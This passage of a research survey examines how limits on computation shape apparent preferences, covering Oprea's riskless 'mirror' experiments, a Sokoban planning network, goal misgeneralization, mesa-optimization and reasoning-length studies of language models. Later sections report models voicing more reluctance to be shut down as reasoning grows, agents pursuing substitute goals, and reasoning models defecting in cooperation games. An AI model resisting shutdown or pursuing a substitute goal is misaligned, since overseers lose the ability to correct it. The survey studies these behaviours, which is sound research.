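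These results show that measured patience depends on the conditions of the decision, but noisy estimates are only one possible explanation. For example, an hour's wait might let a temptation fade. Gabaix and Laibson allow for such explanations, since they expect ordinary impatience to exist alongside the effect they describe.

### Caution about payoffs that carry no risk

Shading can also make an agent appear to have attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent values gambles on a scale from $0 to $25, and moves each estimate a fifth of the way towards the middle of the scale. It values a 10% chance of $25 at $4.50 instead of the average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance at $20.50 instead of $22.50. The agent therefore seems to like risk when a gain is unlikely and dislike it when a gain is likely. If the payoffs are losses, both apparent attitudes reverse.

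Experimenters have repeatedly found these four tendencies, known as the fourfold pattern, in people. They have also found loss aversion, in which people give losses more weight than equal gains. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes both. On a common interpretation, it is part of people's preferences to overweight small chances, underweight large ones and particularly dislike losing.

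In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the same patterns appear when there is no risk. He showed people 100 boxes containing money, such as 90 boxes with $25 and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, it added up the money in all the boxes and divided by 100, so these boxes paid $22.50 for certain. Participants valued each set by choosing between it and a list of sure amounts that rose in steps of $1. Anyone who valued the mirror version of this example well above or below $22.50 was making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

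In the main experiment, 184 people each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, with either the lotteries or the mirrors first. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of participants as showing the patterns in mirrors. Only 14% showed them in lotteries alone, as people would if the patterns came purely from attitudes to risk.

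Hard arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the results, which barely changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100. They were somewhat weaker, but still present, among university students who had more training and faced stakes five times as high. Oprea argues that the options are complex, in that valuing them properly takes effort, and that people use shortcuts to avoid that effort. He concluded that much of what economists had called risk preference is error, and that policymakers shouldn't treat it as something people want.

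In a simpler account of how complexity could affect choices, *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) models a person who subtracts a penalty for complexity from a lottery's expected utility. Such a person prefers the simpler of two equally good lotteries, and will often look cautious. If mirrors carried the same penalty, people would undervalue all of them, but Oprea's participants overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains. A penalty alone therefore can't explain his results, though shading towards the middle could. If the penalty stands for the effort of thinking, it is a limit that hides what the person wants, but if the person just likes simple options, it is part of what they want.

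### The dispute over the mirrors

Before valuing anything, Oprea's participants answered four questions about how lotteries paid and four about how mirrors paid, and could try again until they were right. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on these questions. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly, and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On this account, the match between lotteries and mirrors came largely from people who hadn't understood the task.

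Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, reported on the blog Data Colada that about 21% of Oprea's participants made incoherent valuations, such as valuing 10% of $25 more than 90% of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Some participants probably thought that the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. The correct value of a 10% mirror is $2.50, and most of the amounts on the list are higher, so a random answer will probably be too high. For a 90% mirror, it will probably be too low. A careless person would make the same errors with lotteries. In July 2025, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) announced a revision of the critique, which argues that such noise also explains the correlation between lottery and mirror valuations.

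Oprea defended his results in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025). The critics had removed everyone who made an error but had also switched from means to medians. In every task he examined, the mean valuation of mirrors among people with no errors still differed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory. The correlation between lottery and mirror valuations was also about as strong as before. He added that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. The error rate on the mirror questions that could reveal confusion with lotteries fell by more than half from the first to the last.

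The means and medians are compatible. More than half of the error-free participants valued most mirrors exactly right, which puts the median at the correct value. About three quarters of the errors went in the direction prospect theory predicts, which moves the mean. Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, argues that the median is the better summary because the question is how many people behave this way, and only 3% of people gave a value near the mean for the 10% mirror. But both sides expect lopsided errors, which could come from shortcuts that people also use for lotteries, or from random answers on a list with more room on one side.

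Oprea also says that his critics misread his claim. His argument rests on the direction of the errors in mirrors and on the correlation between people's behaviour with mirrors and with lotteries. He doesn't hold that the two tasks are the same, or that the error rate in one measures the error rate in the other. His claim is weaker than the 97% figure might suggest, and easier to defend. It means that a fourfold pattern isn't enough to show that someone has unusual risk preferences, but it doesn't establish how much of the pattern in other experiments is error.

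*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, March 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, a set of experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. In riskless versions, the second option instead paid a fixed sum that participants had to calculate. The sure amount was $1 above the other option's average payoff in about half the tasks and $1 below it in the rest, so someone who always took the higher average would choose the sure amount about 50% of the time.

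In the first experiment, participants filled in a table of each option's possible payments and their probabilities, either before each choice or after all of them. Another experiment, with 1,200 people, copied Oprea's way of displaying the options, and half the participants saw a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. The results table shows how often people chose the sure amount, or its counterpart in the riskless tasks.

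| Condition | Risky tasks | Riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Payment tables after all choices | 76% | 64% |
| Payment tables before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's display | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's display with a reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's display, people with no quiz errors | 81% | 49% |

People chose the sure amount about three quarters of the time or more in every risky condition. In the riskless tasks, they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time when they had filled in the payment table as though the task involved risk, compared with 53% when they hadn't. This suggests that they preferred the "safe" option in these tasks mainly because they misunderstood what they were choosing.

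Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's defence that quiz errors mostly reflect low effort. If low effort produces caution in both kinds of task, people who made no quiz errors should look less cautious in the risky tasks too, but they looked slightly more cautious. Quiz errors also predicted later confusion about the riskless tasks, even though participants had received corrections.

These results make it likely that confusion produced much of the match in Oprea's experiment. They don't settle the whole dispute, partly because Bernheim and colleagues didn't test the full fourfold pattern or loss aversion. They studied caution over small stakes, and whether people take more risk when both options' chances of winning shrink in proportion. They also don't conclude that risky choices are free of error. Their payment tables missed many of the objective mistakes in the riskless tasks, and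 could have missed mistakes in the risky ones.

One of their smaller experiments found that difficulty had a modest effect on people who could do the sums. The 375 participants calculated the riskless payments before choosing and were right more than 90% of the time. When the counterpart of the gamble was worth more than the other option, 93% chose it if its value appeared as a plain number and the other option needed calculating, but only 84% chose it if it was the one that needed calculating. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people avoid options whose value they aren't sure they have calculated correctly. To an observer, this doubt about a calculation would look like caution about the payoff. The effect almost disappeared when the other option was worth more, so it may depend on the details of the task.

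### Checking whether a preference is stable

A preference measured at one level of difficulty may not hold at another. In Oprea's data, asking people to state a value directly instead of choosing from a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Predicting someone's choices under one of those methods from a risk attitude estimated with the other could therefore be badly wrong. The taste for sure amounts in Bernheim and colleagues' risky tasks is more likely to be a real preference, because it persisted across several changes in instructions and display.

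Giving an agent more computation can also test whether its apparent impatience is real. An impatient agent that already judges payoffs accurately will make the same choices, but a patient agent with noisy estimates should wait for larger payoffs more often, unless it repeats the same mistake in every simulation.

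## A game-playing network that plays less greedily with more time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network learned from reward alone and was not given a search procedure or a model of the game. Its success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5% when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

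In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of the network to find out what the extra time changes. Their puzzles have four boxes on a 10×10 grid. The network loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and gains 10 for finishing the puzzle.

### Time to think before the first move

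The network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step it receives an image of the board, runs three layers of computation three times to update that state, and chooses a direction. To add a *thinking step*, researchers show it the same board again and ignore the direction it chooses. This changes the internal state but not the board or the network's learned weights, so the extra time can't train a new goal into the network.

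Six thinking steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles by 4.7 percentage points, from about 77% to 81%. This is a net gain, because the network also failed some puzzles it had solved without the extra time.

| Result with six thinking steps | Share of puzzles |
|---|---|
| Solved only with the extra time | 6.9% |
| Solved only without the extra time | 2.2% |
| Solved both ways, higher score with extra time | 19.0% |
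| Solved both ways, same score | 50.2% |
| Solved both ways, lower score with extra time | 5.3% |
| Failed both ways | 16.5% |

On puzzles that the network solves only with extra time, it pushes its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it doesn't get that time. In one example, it nudges box C to the right, then blocks box B's path while pushing box A towards its target. With six thinking steps, it deals with box A first, which leaves room for the other two. A smaller version of the network changes in the same way, placing the first three boxes later and the last one sooner when it has extra time.

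The training reward gives the network little reason to favor quick rewards, although an observer might conclude that the hurried network favors them. Training discounted future rewards by 3% per step. Suppose that a push earns its point four steps early but ruins a puzzle that would have taken 30 steps, the median for the training puzzles. At that discount, earning the point early is worth about 0.1 points, and the lost bonus was worth about 4. If we ignore the other rewards, an observer who assumed perfect planning would have to infer a discount of more than 10% per step to explain the push. An agent with noisy estimates can appear impatient in much the same way.

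The four-step figure comes only from puzzles that the network solved with extra time but failed without it. It describes how the network fails when it is short of time, and is weak evidence of how greedy the network is on a typical puzzle.

### Reading the plan

If the network pushes too early because its plan is unfinished, the plan should improve during the thinking steps. To check, Taufeeque and colleagues used a *probe*, a simple model that makes predictions from a network's internal activity. Their probe uses the internal state at each square to predict which way the network will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. Together, these predictions form a map of routes from boxes to targets. The probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. During thinking steps, the routes grew longer and matched the network's later moves more closely.

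A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. The researchers therefore altered the internal state until the probe's output changed to a different direction, and checked whether the network pushed the box that way. It did so in 49% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the puzzle unsolvable. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious dead end, though three attempts make the test easier. When they forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better one and followed it, as expected if its objective had stayed the same.

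Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steered another copy of the network over whole puzzles that had a short route and a long one. They altered its internal state to discourage the short route and suggest the first move of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. Someone who saw only the moves might have thought that the network preferred longer routes.

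Bush and colleagues also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more clearly a probe could read the plan in a version, the more additional puzzles that version solved when it had five thinking steps. This correlation fits the explanation that extra time helps by improving the plan, although both measures could have risen because the network was getting better at the game.

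### Walking in circles

The network sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box. This looks aimless because every step loses 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call it "pacing" and recorded 13,702 circles on medium-difficulty puzzles. Most of the circles began within the first five steps.

The probe's results suggest that the network develops its plan while pacing. On hard puzzles, the probe's predictions scored 51% at the start of a circle, on a measure that penalizes both missed pushes and false alarms. At the same stage of other puzzles, when the network wasn't pacing, they scored 68%. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and 0.60 at other times. A poor plan has more room to improve, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that pacing is useful.

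Better evidence comes from giving the network time in other ways. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The researchers also interrupted the network just before it began a circle and gave it as many thinking steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of puzzles, at least its next 30 steps matched those it had taken after walking the circle.

They also trained new versions of the network that could wait in place. The penalty for moving was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for waiting ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. When the penalty for waiting was smaller, the networks waited more, but the total number of steps they spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. One would expect this if most of the circling had been a way to gain time.

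Pacing therefore works like a simple form of metareasoning, in which the network gives up reward for more computation. Ignoring discounting, a four-step circle loses 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of earning the 10-point bonus by more than four percentage points. The network need not calculate this tradeoff, since training could have reinforced harmless moves in situations where the plan was still poor. A probe trained to detect whether the network was pacing did little better than one that always predicted pacing, so the network may not even represent that it is pacing.

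### How the network builds its plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the computation behind the plan. The network's internal state consists of 96 grids of numbers, and 59 of them hold the planned routes. In a grid for rightward pushes, for example, a high number on a square means the network plans to push a box right from there. When the researchers stopped these 59 grids from carrying information between steps, the success rate fell by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by only about 10%.

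The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets, and extends them square by square until they meet. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take over. If two routes would push the same box in different directions, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. The researchers found the same main components in four more networks trained separately.

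Bush and colleagues inferred from their probes that the network plans from both ends. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) later gave teams of AI agents the same research question and a trained network, but not Bush and colleagues' findings. The agents recovered 75.8% of the findings on average but missed the planning from both ends. This check is only partly independent because Chung worked on both studies.

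Researchers disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think its planning strongly resembles a search that extends many routes in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, predicting how each would turn out and choosing the best. In 2024 they found little evidence of this, but had low confidence in that conclusion. They couldn't find a separate value for each plan, and the puzzles that needed more thinking steps weren't generally the ones that required more work from a standard search algorithm. Their later work found competing routes, but the network chooses between them by the strength of their activations, which doesn't account for the penalty for each step.

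Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network usually takes short routes because it finishes planning them first. An observer who knew about the step penalty might instead conclude that the network prefers short routes. In one puzzle with routes of 13 and 7 squares, they set the network's internal state so that its plan for each route was two squares from complete, and the network took the longer route. When they left three squares to plan on the long route and two on the short one, it took the short one.

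They conclude that the network really values here the plan closest to completion. The experiment does not establish this, since it used a single puzzle and an artificial starting state. Completing short routes first could also be the planner's way of satisfying a preference for short routes, and the two explanations predict much the same moves on ordinary puzzles. In the earlier notation, the experiment shows that the habit depends on the planner *P* but does not determine the goal *R*.

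The same work describes the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network plans, but less about what it is planning for. With 1.29 million parameters, it is small compared with the language-model agents that researchers have begun to study with probes, but the researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

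### Other networks, and a limit that time doesn't remove

Extra computation also improves planning in a network with a different design. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) built a Sokoban player that carries nothing over between moves. Before each move, it repeats the same block of computation up to 16 times, stopping early if its choice has settled. They used probes on its internal state to predict the pushes in an optimal solution. Between the first and sixteenth repetitions, accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth push ahead. More computation can therefore improve the next move without making the long-term plan much more detailed.

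On puzzles it solved, this network used about 6 repetitions when few pushes remained and more than 10 when many did. The number of repetitions had no clear relation to difficulty on puzzles it failed, so an observer could infer little from the network's effort about how hard those puzzles were.

Some of the planning can also happen between moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compared two-layer and four-layer Sokoban networks that both carried an internal state forward. The two-layer network started with a less complete plan but caught up over the next few steps, and the two performed almost equally well. An agent that does little computation per move may therefore be short-sighted only at the start.

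Extra thinking steps don't overcome all of the network's limits. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced their network's output layer so that it could play on larger grids, and tested it on puzzles where it had to push boxes through long zigzag corridors. It solved these puzzles on grids up to 15×15 but failed on anything larger, however many thinking steps it had. An observer who relied on extra time to reveal the network's goal might conclude that solving the larger puzzles wasn't its goal.

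Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced the network's failures on large grids to the numbers that represent a route, which fade as the route gets longer. The network had trained only on small grids, where it rarely needed long routes. When they multiplied the weights that maintain its internal state by 1.2, the network solved zigzag puzzles on grids up to 25×25.

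## How limits during training change the goal that is learned

Extra thinking steps did not change the Sokoban network's weights, so they could only affect how well it pursued whatever goal it already had. A limit that applies while engineers design or train an agent can change the goal itself, because a limited agent sometimes does better with a goal that differs from its designer's.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, separates two reward functions that engineers usually treat as one. The designer's reward *R<sub>O</sub>* measures how well the agent has done. The internal reward *R* is what the agent tries to maximise. If agent *G* acts in environment *M* and produces a history *h*, the best internal reward is

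$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[U_{R_O}(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\big],$$

where *U* adds up the designer's reward over the history and 𝓡 is the set of internal rewards on offer. The designer tries each internal reward in turn and keeps the one that makes the agent do best by the designer's standard. If *R<sub>O</sub>* is in the set, the winner can't do worse than *R<sub>O</sub>*. An agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward, since it would already do as well as possible with *R<sub>O</sub>*.

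The same problem arises in nature, with evolution as the designer. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings food or comfort. Singh, Lewis and colleagues suggest in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that evolution made exploring rewarding in itself because it helped animals reproduce.

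### An agent that finds more food by seeking novelty

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on a simulated bird in a 3×3 grid of dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The bird can plan ahead without limit, but it can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. Remembering them would require a larger model of the world and more computation.

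The researchers gave the bird an internal reward with two parts:

$$R = \beta_E \times (1 \text{ if it has just eaten}) + \beta_c \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right).$$

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing from the second part, while an action it hasn't taken for ten steps earns 0.9 times β<sub>c</sub>. A search for the weights that led the bird to eat the most worms found 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty. With these weights, an action the bird hasn't taken for ten steps earns about six times as much as a worm.

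| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Random moves | 6.0 |
| Best internal reward | 74.5 |
| No memory limit, designer's goal | 115.3 |

Under the designer's reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps because it tended to get stuck searching the same place. The novelty reward kept it moving between corridors, and the bird ate 65% as many worms as an agent that kept track of where the worm could be.

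In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. A better internal reward sometimes helped as much as planning two moves further ahead. The benefit disappeared when the bird could plan eight moves ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid.

An observer who could read the bird's internal reward perfectly would correctly conclude that the bird mainly wants novelty and slightly likes worms, even though its designer cares only about worms. To infer the designer's objective, the observer would also need to know what the bird couldn't see or remember.

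### When the limit is lifted

An internal reward that helps a limited agent can hold it back later. In one of Sorg's examples, an agent must learn to feed itself within a fixed lifetime. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Worms are easy to find and eat. To catch a fish, the agent must carry a worm around barriers to a pond without eating it, and learning to catch fish takes about 12,000 steps.

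With a lifetime of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have time to make the effort worthwhile. The best internal reward for these lifetimes strongly rewards eating worms and punishes eating fish, even though the designer prefers fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, it rewards fish and punishes worms. The value the designer places on each food is the same for every lifetime.

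Sorg compared the agent built for 25,000 steps with the one built for 26,000. The first quickly began earning a steady 0.04 per step from worms. The second earned less at first, but by step 26,000 it had pulled ahead by fishing. If the first agent unexpectedly lived much longer, its reward would still discourage it from fishing, and better learning would make it avoid fish more reliably.

Rewarding an agent for a step towards the goal can lead it to stop at that step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must use a ladder to get a key. The agent's learned reward function gave it a reward for reaching the top rung, and it stayed there indefinitely. A reward for climbing might help an agent that can't plan as far as the key, but this agent could keep collecting the reward without ever going for the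 key.

Sorg's experiments, like the farm simulation by Singhi and colleagues, do not show whether ordinary training would produce a substitute goal. In both cases, the researchers found the internal reward by a separate search and gave it to the agent. Ordinary training instead adjusts a network's weights to earn more of the designer's reward, and nobody chooses the goal the network learns.

### Short episodes in training

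Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example from ordinary training in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent earned 1 point for each apple it collected and lost 1 point each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

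The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In tests lasting 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, in which there were sometimes no monsters left, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

The short episodes limited what the agent experienced, not how long it could think before each move. Valuing shields for their own sake worked well in training, so nothing corrected it. The agent's behaviour fell between the two extremes, because it collected more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would. Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour, so their result doesn't show that the network represents shields as something to pursue.

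Later training without the limit might not remove a goal learned under it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in new mazes. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first target, even when the second target didn't share them. Agents also learned to value the second target's other feature much less when the two targets shared a feature than when they didn't. None of these agents had a special limit on computation, but the results suggest that a goal learned under such a limit could persist after the limit is removed.

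### Penalties on running time and description length

Training scores a network on its outputs, and several internal goals may produce equally good ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argues that other pressures could then determine which goal the network learns. It considers penalties on running time and on description length, the amount of information needed to specify the network.

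Penalties on description length and running time could affect whether a network learns to search for good actions. A penalty on description length favours search, because a general method for solving mazes can be much shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. A penalty on running time favours rules of thumb, because the network can learn them during training and then apply them quickly.

Hubinger and colleagues sketch the tradeoff with a simple model. Training has *P* units of optimisation to spend on *N* situations that each call for different behaviour. Building a network that can do *x* units of its own search uses up *f(x)* of them, so the total for each situation is

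$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose *f(x)* = 10*x*, where *x* is the amount of search. Across *N* situations, each unit of search adds 1 to every situation and takes away 10/*N*, so search is worthwhile if there are more than ten situations. A tight limit on running time caps *x*, so the agent relies more on rules learned in advance.

If the network does search, a time penalty could also change what it searches for. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe slightly reduces her chance of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing her toe without that calculation. Likewise, suppose a network that pursues the designer's goal scores 95 using 100 units of computation, and one that pursues a substitute scores 90 using 20. With a penalty of 0.05 per unit, the first scores higher, 90 to 89. With a penalty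 of 0.1, the second scores higher, 88 to 85. Hubinger and colleagues call the time penalty a "double-edged sword" because it discourages learned search but favours substitute goals if search still develops.

They expect a penalty on description length to favour substitute goals too. Many wrong goals fit the training data, and some are probably simpler than the right one.

A limit can also make a wrong goal look right. Suppose an agent can achieve its goal through a simple plan that the designer likes or a complicated one that the designer doesn't. An agent that has time to find only the simple plan will do well in training, then behave differently once it has enough time to find the complicated one.

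All of this was a hypothesis in 2019, and Hubinger and colleagues offered no experiments. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) restates the simplicity argument, and experiments since 2019 have tested related ideas. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that networks' tendency to learn simple functions depends on their design and doesn't suit every task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents trained for the highest average reward could learn substitute goals in grid worlds. Methods that focus on the environments where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust. Brown and Young found that shape influenced their agents' goals more than colour did, so how easily a network can detect a feature may matter, as well as how simple the feature is to describe.

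These experiments make it plausible that details of training affect which goal an agent learns. They varied the networks' design, the training objective and the sequence of tasks, but not a penalty on running time or description length, so the main claim remains open. Researchers could test it directly by training maze agents like Brown and Young's with and without a running-time penalty, then removing the penalty and comparing which objects the agents pursue.

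Reasoning models are the closest modern counterpart, since developers often penalise long answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many of these penalties, and *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a correctness reward often makes performance worse. Both papers focus on accuracy and efficiency, which reveal little about goals.

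### Training under a fixed token budget

Developers can also limit thinking by cutting off answers at a fixed length during training. *Budget Internalization* trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a cap of 4,000 tokens per answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong or unfinished one earned 0. The paper then tested the model on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with various token limits.

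The trained model's accuracy was 34.8 percentage points higher than the original's with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower with a limit of 64,000. Under the larger limit, the trained model wrote only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 for the original. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main training runs, across three model families.

The researchers varied the training to find the cause. Most of these runs used a cap of 8,000 tokens, but the two that trained the model to imitate its own answers used 4,000.

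| Training | AIME accuracy with 8,000 tokens | AIME accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Added penalty for nearing the cap | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Unfinished attempts prompted for an answer | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Easier problems | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| Imitating correct answers that were naturally short | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitating correct answers cut short | 18.5% | 40.4% |

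How training treats unfinished answers seems to matter most. In standard training, a promising line of reasoning that reaches the cap receives no more reward than a wrong answer, so the model learns to avoid long reasoning. Prompting the model for an answer at the cap prevented nearly all of the later loss, but also removed the gain within the budget. No method kept both the full gain and the original model's accuracy with 64,000 tokens.

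Scores fell less on other tasks. With 64,000 tokens available, the model given standard training with the 8,000-token cap scored 2.2 points lower than the original on science questions and 1.0 point lower on programming. Its programming answers were less than a quarter as long as the original's, so for some uses the cap did little harm and saved a lot of computation.

The study is better evidence about the trained model's skill than about its goals, because it measured accuracy and length and never gave the model a choice that would separate one goal from another. It therefore doesn't show that the model cares more about being brief than being right, though an observer might conclude that. When the researchers removed the 4,000-token model's final answer and made it continue, up to four times, it wrote about 2,700 more tokens but was no more accurate on AIME with the 64,000-token limit. If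 it had kept its skill and only preferred to stop early, the extra tokens should have improved its accuracy, although 2,700 is far fewer than the original model used.

Shah and colleagues attribute a failure to a wrong goal only if the system could still achieve the right one, perhaps after a little retraining. The study doesn't establish that this model could. To test the model's goals, researchers could first restore its skill by briefly training it on long solutions, then check whether it still cut its reasoning short when only accuracy counted.

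## How language models' choices change with reasoning length and deadlines

Training under a token cap changes a model's weights, but researchers can also keep the weights fixed and vary only how long the model reasons before it answers, much as Taufeeque and colleagues gave their Sokoban network thinking steps. Most such studies measure accuracy. In a few, researchers ask the model what it wants, or have it choose between its own interests and someone else's, and check whether the choice depends on the amount of reasoning.

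### Answers about being shut down

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models 15 sets of questions about behaviour that matters for safety. One set, Survival Instinct, covers how the model feels about being turned off. In a typical question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must choose whether it is okay with that. The researchers counted how often each model chose the answer that showed no wish to keep running.

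The researchers varied how much the models reasoned by writing a budget into the prompt, along with a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink". For Claude and the open-weight models, they set a maximum number of tokens, up to 16,384, and in one condition they switched reasoning off. OpenAI's models don't allow that, so the researchers used a low, medium or high setting.

As its reasoning grew longer, Claude Sonnet 4 went from accepting being turned off in 60% of its answers to accepting it in 47%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71%. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question and deny having any sense of self-preservation. With 1,024 reasoning tokens, it acknowledged a preference for continuing but mostly discussed whether the system was still useful. With 16,384 reasoning tokens, its language became more emotional. It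 described a reluctance to stop talking to people and helping them, and often questioned whether this reluctance was real or simulated.

Gema and colleagues singled out Survival Instinct because it showed a clear trend, unlike most of the other sets. Several models gave fewer of the desired answers about accepting correction once they could reason at all, but further reasoning made little difference. As OpenAI's o3-mini reasoned longer, it gave fewer of the desired answers about short-term rewards and more of them about survival. With 15 sets and several models, a few trends could appear by chance, so Sonnet 4's result needs repeating on new questions. The prompts for longer reasoning were also worded differently, and "ultrathink" might make answers more searching as well as longer.

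Other experiments in the same paper show that extra reasoning can lead a model away from a clear goal. In one, models had to count an apple and an orange in a prompt that also included irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In another, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it some students with their actual grades largely fixed the problem. Extra reasoning seems to bring in considerations that sound relevant, and the examples gave the model something to check them against, which it doesn't have when the question is how it feels to be unplugged.

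### Cooperation in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether reasoning makes models less generous, mainly using a public goods game. Four players each choose whether to keep their points or contribute them to a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. If each player starts with 100 points, a player who contributes gets only 50 of them back, so each player always ends up with more by keeping them. But if everyone contributes, each player finishes with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

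GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. When it had to reason in steps first, its contribution rate fell sharply by the fifth or sixth step and was 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also reduced contributions by more than half.

GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, so their content changed along with their number. In one five-step trial, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which gave the model a goal to aim for. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of thinking for longer from the effect of thinking about self-interest.

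Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models in several games. The table also includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by not cooperating but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperated, public goods | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Share given, dictator game |
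|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
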